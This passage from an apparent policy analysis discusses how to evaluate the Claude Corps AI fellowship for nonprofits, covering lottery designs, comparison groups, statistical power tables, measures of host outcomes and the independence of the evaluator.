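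As of early December 2026, none of the three organizations appears to have published an evaluation plan. Social Finance, which leads the measurement, has a project page for Claude Corps that lists no outcomes and mentions no comparison group. In its launch post, Social Finance hopes for results at three levels (workers, organizations and "the field") but doesn't say what it will measure at any of them.

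MDRC, a nonprofit research firm, is evaluating Social Finance's earlier Google Career Certificates Fund, which pays for job training. MDRC's *Google's Career Certificates Initiative* publicly outlines the evaluation's questions and data sources. The outcomes include employment, earnings, use of public benefits, food security, housing and health. The data come from intake forms, the training providers' records, a survey and official earnings records.

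A list of measures is most useful if it is published before the results. "A good job" could mean any full-time job, one that pays more than $60,000, or one that involves AI, and an organization that chooses the definition afterward can pick whichever makes its results look best. CodePath has already described its graduates' success in several ways that don't match.

### Why before-and-after figures would mislead

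Suppose a fellow earned $35,000 a year before Claude Corps and earns $65,000 a year after it. The program probably didn't cause all of the $30,000 increase, because people in their early twenties usually earn more as they gain experience, and people selected for their drive would often have found better jobs anyway.

Google's *Two years of progress for the Google Career Certificates Fund* (Johnson, 2024) reported that more than 70 percent of certificate graduates had a positive career outcome, such as a new job, a raise or a promotion, within six months. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have had one anyway. The figure also leaves out everyone who didn't finish. According to MDRC's *Can a Remote Sectoral Training Model Foster Inclusive Economic Mobility?*, estimates of completion rates on Coursera, which hosts the courses, range from under 4 percent to about 30 percent.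 If 20 of every 100 people who start a course finish it, and 70 percent of those 20 have a positive outcome, that is 14 of every 100 starters.

Claude Corps could make the same mistake by surveying only the fellows who complete the year.

Hosts are a self-selected group too. Anthropic looks for "readiness for AI adoption" when it chooses them, and some, such as StriveTogether, already used AI. AI models are also improving quickly. If a nonprofit writes grant reports twice as fast in October 2027 as in October 2026, much of the improvement may come from a better version of Claude, which the nonprofit would have had even without a fellow.

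### Finding a fair comparison for fellows

The most convincing method would be a lottery. Selectors would screen applicants as they do now and list everyone who qualified. If 1,200 people qualified for Cohort 3's 600 places, a computer would pick 600 of them at random. The two groups would be equally driven and capable on average, so any later difference between them larger than chance could produce would be the effect of being offered a place.

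The evaluator would have to keep counting everyone who won a place, including people who turned it down or quit in the third month. Dropping them would mean comparing unusually persistent winners with everyone who lost.

Cohort 3 suits a lottery best because it's the largest group, its applications are still open, and it's the last cohort now planned. Anthropic lets people it turned down for an earlier cohort apply again, so some of the comparison group for Cohort 1 could be fellows by August 2027.

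To avoid rejecting the best applicant by chance, the selectors could admit their clear favorites outright and hold a lottery only among people they find hard to separate. The result would then apply only to those borderline applicants, but they are probably the people a larger program would add. A lottery also needn't reduce the number of places, since 600 people would get one either way.

Without a lottery, the evaluator could compare fellows with similar people outside the program. The Urban Education Institute at the University of Texas at San Antonio did this for a Goodwill training program, using state wage records to compare 555 students with adults of similar backgrounds, education and work history. But Claude Corps selects for drive, which wage records don't measure.

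Applicants who reached the final interviews but didn't get a place would be a better comparison group for the fellows than people who never applied. They wanted the job, met the eligibility rules and did the same take-home assessment, so the evaluator could pair fellows with finalists who had similar scores. However, whatever made the selectors prefer the fellows might also help them find work even without the program.

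The take-home could also be used to test skills. Fellows and unsuccessful finalists could do similar tasks a year later, all with the same AI model, so that nobody scored higher just because they had a newer one. A second part without AI would show whether they could spot errors themselves. The program would probably have to pay the finalists to take part.

### How large an effect the numbers could reveal

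Even a perfect lottery can miss a real benefit if too few people take part. The following example is an illustration with assumed numbers, not the organizers' own calculation. Suppose 70 percent of the comparison group have a good job a year after the fellowship ends. The smallest difference that a study could reliably detect is then about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

- p is the share of the comparison group with a good job, here 0.7. The term p(1 − p) reflects how much the results vary by chance. It is largest when half the people have good jobs and zero when everyone does.
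- n is the number of people in each group. The 2 is there because both groups vary by chance.
- The square root gives the typical size of a gap that luck alone would produce. With 100 people in each group, it is about 6.5 percentage points.
- 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The first number sets a 5 percent significance level, which means that a useless program would appear to make a difference only one time in 20. The second sets 80 percent power, which means that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times in five.

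| Fellows studied | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference | A year after the last of them finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 | 100 | 18 points | October 2028 |
| Cohorts 1 and 2 | 400 | 9 points | March 2029 |
| Cohort 3 | 600 | 7 points | August 2029 |
| All three cohorts | 1,000 | 6 points | August 2029 |

If the study included only Cohort 1, about 88 percent of fellows would need good jobs for it to have a good chance of detecting the benefit. That would take a larger gain than the one in Maryland's service program, where the employment gap was less than nine points. A study with 100 people in each group would detect a true gain of nine points only about three times in ten. When it did, it would overstate the gain, because a gap has to reach roughly 13 points to be statistically significant.

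If only half of each group answered the survey, the smallest detectable difference would rise to 26 points, and the people who replied might not be typical. Differences between fellows with and without a degree would also be hard to detect, since each group would be only part of the 100.

A bigger comparison group helps somewhat and is cheap because the program doesn't pay its members salaries. With 100 fellows and 1,000 unsuccessful applicants, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 13 points.

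A gain in earnings would also be hard to detect with so few people. If annual pay typically varied by $25,000 around the average (another assumption), a study with 100 people in each group could detect a gain of about $9,900, and one with 1,000 in each could detect a gain of about $3,100. A study of Cohort 1 would miss a gain of $8,251, the size of Year Up's, about one time in three.

Even without a large sample, the organizers will still learn from Cohort 1 how many fellows quit, how often matches fail, and whether hosts give fellows the data they need. They can also see which projects staff use. If nearly every fellow struggled to find work afterward, that would be a clear warning even without statistical analysis.

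The first-year review will come too early to measure most career results. Cohorts 2 and 3 will have started before Cohort 1 finishes in October 2027, and a fellow who has just left may still be looking for work. Tessler, Schaberg and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized trial of federally backed technology training, reported in *Training for High-Tech Jobs*. They found no effect on labor market outcomes after 7 to 14 months, and had expected none so soon. A review in late 2027 that found no gain in pay would therefore be weak evidence against Claude Corps.

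### Finding a fair comparison for hosts

Anthropic could measure the program's effect on hosts by comparing early hosts with deferred ones. If more nonprofits qualify than a cohort can take, Anthropic defers some of them to the next cohort. Deferred hosts also want a fellow and, under the published rules, already subscribe to Claude, so the comparison would isolate what a fellow adds beyond the software.

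On the published schedule, Cohort 1's placements began around 9 November 2026 and Cohort 2's will begin around 29 March 2027, so only the first group has fellows for about 20 weeks. That may be enough time to see whether staff use AI more, but it's too short to learn whether a tool stays in use after the person who built it leaves. To learn that, the evaluator would need to compare against hosts that waited much longer for a fellow or never got one.

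The comparison would be fair only if Anthropic chose the first hosts at random. If it picked the most prepared ones for October, they would probably look better in March even without a fellow. Fully remote nonprofits couldn't join Cohort 1, so the evaluator should leave them out of the comparison. Waiting can also change how a nonprofit behaves. A clinic that expects a fellow in March may put off its own AI project until then, which would make the early hosts' progress look larger than it was.

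Results are also hard to compare across hosts because their goals differ. The Montgomery County Food Bank wants to get more food to families, and the Reef Environmental Education Foundation wants good surveys of coral reefs, so no single number measures both. Anthropic's application worksheet for hosts lists 16 areas of work, so 400 hosts would average only 25 per area, and even two food banks may use their fellows for different things.

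Some measures could apply to nearly every host, though none of them captures its mission directly.

| Common measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How staff use AI | Repeat the questions from the application form | Heavy use may not help clients |
| Written procedures that a new employee can follow | Ask to see them | Staff may ignore them |
| Time spent on a routine task | Time the work before and after | Faster work may be worse |
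| Progress on the host's own problem | Have outsiders score it without knowing who had a fellow | Some problems are easier than others |
| Tools still in use | Check six months after the fellow leaves | A running tool may give wrong answers |

The application form would be a good starting point, because it already records each nonprofit's use of AI, its staff's training and the problems it wants solved. A year later, an evaluator could ask the nonprofits that didn't get a fellow what became of those problems, since some may have solved them by simpler means.

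Cohort 1 might be more informative about hosts' habits than about fellows' careers, because the program's effect on hosts could be much larger. If 10 percent of comparison nonprofits have written AI procedures after a year, then by the same formula, 50 nonprofits in each group could be enough to detect a difference of 17 percentage points. A full-time fellow could plausibly produce a difference that large.

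A host could run its own trial to learn whether AI advances its mission. If a fellow at the Montgomery County Food Bank built a tool to forecast demand, the food bank could use it for a randomly chosen half of the pantries it supplies and compare how often each half ran short. A legal aid group could send some callers through an AI screener and others through its usual intake. Such a trial would measure the tool's effect on something clients care about, though not the effect of the whole fellowship. Running it would also be good training for the fellow.

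### Who checks the results

Social Finance leads the evaluation while also managing the program's money and helping the program expand. Anthropic expects Social Finance to build a "longer-term financial vehicle" for that expansion, and a disappointing evaluation would make the vehicle harder to build.

There is a reasonable case for combining these jobs. An outside evaluator may spend months negotiating for records that the fund manager already has, and its report may arrive after the important decisions have been made. A manager who sees the results can act on them at once. When the Google fund launched, Social Finance's chief executive, Tracy Palandjian, promised to "allocate more funds to whoever is delivering better results." A manager who controls the funding can also insist that everyone report properly.

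The results that are quickest to collect are often the least informative about what a program achieved. According to Social Finance's *Google Career Certificates Fund* (2023), part of training providers' funding depends on graduation and job placement rates. That gives providers a reason to work hard for their students, but also a reason to enroll people who would have found jobs anyway. Only a comparison group would show how many graduates found jobs because of the training.

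Social Finance brought in MDRC as what it calls the Google fund's "independent nonprofit evaluator". MDRC is running a randomized trial with learners at Merit America, one of the training providers, and using other comparison methods for the rest. It has also studied Social Finance's UP Fund, where students repay a share of their later income. Its early brief on four of the UP Fund's training providers suggested that students learned skills useful for finding jobs, but did not yet show that they earned more.

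This record is encouraging about Social Finance's methods, but it includes few results so far. The Google fund aims to help 20,000 people gain more than $1 billion in wages over a decade, or about $5,000 a year each. Johnson reported that it had helped more than 6,000 by November 2024. MDRC has since published early findings on people who enrolled between 2022 and 2025. Social Finance's summary describes solid progress among those who reached the core of the training, along with continuing difficulties in finding work. The summary gives no estimate of the effect on earnings, more than four years after the fund began.

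Social Finance could lead the Claude Corps evaluation and have an outside evaluator do part of it, as it has for Google. It hasn't named one for Claude Corps. Hiring one wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because Anthropic's money would presumably pay for the evaluation, just as the Google fund supports MDRC's work. The contract would need to let the evaluator publish bad results without anyone's permission.

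The US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, follows a similar principle. Abt Associates helps run CLEAR and also conducts studies that CLEAR reviews. A different company, ICF, reviewed one of Abt's studies, according to CLEAR's *The San Diego Workforce Partnership’s Bridge to Employment in the Healthcare Industry*.

Independent measurement will matter more if the planned financial vehicle ties money to results. Neither Anthropic nor Social Finance has described how the vehicle would work. The Google fund gives people interest-free loans for training, which they repay only if they earn enough, typically $40,000 a year or more. Someone earning $40,000 would pay about $100 a month, which Social Finance uses to fund training for others.

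That model fits courses that cost less than $8,000, but a fellow repaying $100 a month would take 125 years to cover the fellowship's $150,000 cost. The organizers haven't suggested asking fellows to repay anything. More plausibly, hosts could pay part of the salary, or a state could promise money if an agreed share of fellows found good jobs. The state's payment would then depend on how the evaluator defined "good job" and chose the comparison group.
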